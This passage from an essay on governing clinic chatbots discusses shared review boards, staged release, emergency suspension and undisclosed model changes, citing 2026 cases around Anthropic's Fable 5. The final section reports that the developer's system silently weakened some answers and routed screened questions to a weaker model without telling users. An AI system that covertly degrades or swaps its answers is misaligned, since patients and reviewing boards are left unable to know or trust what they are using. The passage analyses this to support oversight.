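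### Sharing the work and releasing in stages

A shared board can spare clinics from repeating the same review. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown et al., 2026) describes how StrokeNet did this. The first 161 trial sites took a median of 27 days to sign an agreement accepting the central board's review, and more than 800 sites have signed since. Renewing the agreements took sites over 100 days on average, partly because the old ones had not yet expired and nobody felt any urgency. The network had to add a second board in 2020 because the university running the first could not easily hire staff when the workload rose.

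A shared review board saves time only if its members give up their own reviews. *ACTIV trials* reports that American sites in a group of COVID-19 trials had to use a single IRB, but many still had to complete local reviews. Native nations have good reason to keep theirs, because a shared board would exercise part of their sovereignty. They could instead share the testing and decide separately. That would save most of the technical work, though a nation might still have to wait for its council to meet.

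Staged release gives a board time to review a model while some people already benefit from it. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April and released Fable 5, with safeguards, to the public in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI for models with advanced hacking ability, and in both cases the company chose who got access first.

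A clinic could start with 50 volunteers and have a nurse read every answer. The volunteers would bear more of the risk, and a small trial would miss rare faults. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, the chance of seeing one in the first 500 conversations is about 5%. The early users should also resemble the later ones, because a trial with young, healthy patients would provide little evidence about people who take eight medicines.

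### Suspending a model in use

A board with the power to suspend a model doesn't have to finish its review before launch. The US government, for example, intervened three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

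The case shows that a suspension can take effect within hours, far faster than any board has reviewed a study. But Anthropic complained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. The order was aimed at some users but affected all of them, including people outside the United States who had no say in it. A community board could avoid both problems by suspending only its own clinic's chatbot and publishing its reasons.

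Suspension can't undo harm already done. The board can act only after someone gets or at least notices a bad answer, so suspension suits a clumsy appointment assistant much better than a tool that advises on insulin. The clinic also needs somebody to watch for problems and a backup such as the night phone line. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can switch off the copies people have already downloaded.

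### Changes nobody announces

All of these designs assume that the board knows which model patients are using, which isn't always the case. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately weakened some answers about building advanced AI and didn't tell users. *Behold Mythos!* reports that after strong complaints, Anthropic changed this so that users would know when the model refused a question or passed it to a weaker model. Fable 5 also kept the same name when it returned from its suspension with updated cybersecurity safeguards.

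*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's software screened each question to Fable 5 and sent some to the less capable Opus 4.8. Even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. If similar screening mistook a patient's question about an overdose for a request for help with poison, the patient could get advice from a different model than the one the clinic's board had approved.

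An unannounced change could make an earlier test result out of date without triggering the review meant to catch it. In a staged release, later patients might get a different system from the one the volunteers tried. Clinics that shared a test might be using different safeguards. An approved use would remain approved even though the chatbot now behaved differently, and a board watching for old faults might suspend that use too late when a new fault appeared.

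A contract that requires the developer to report changes to the model should also cover changes to the safeguards and to the software that chooses which model responds. The clinic would have to allow some urgent repairs before the board could meet, since delaying a fix for a dangerous error would defeat the purpose of the review. The developer could report those repairs the same day, and the board could review them afterwards.

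The clinic should also run its own checks. If its software submitted 100 new questions every night, the clinic would have about a 97% chance within a week of catching a fault that affects one answer in 200. For a fault that affects one answer in 10,000, the chance would be only about 7%.
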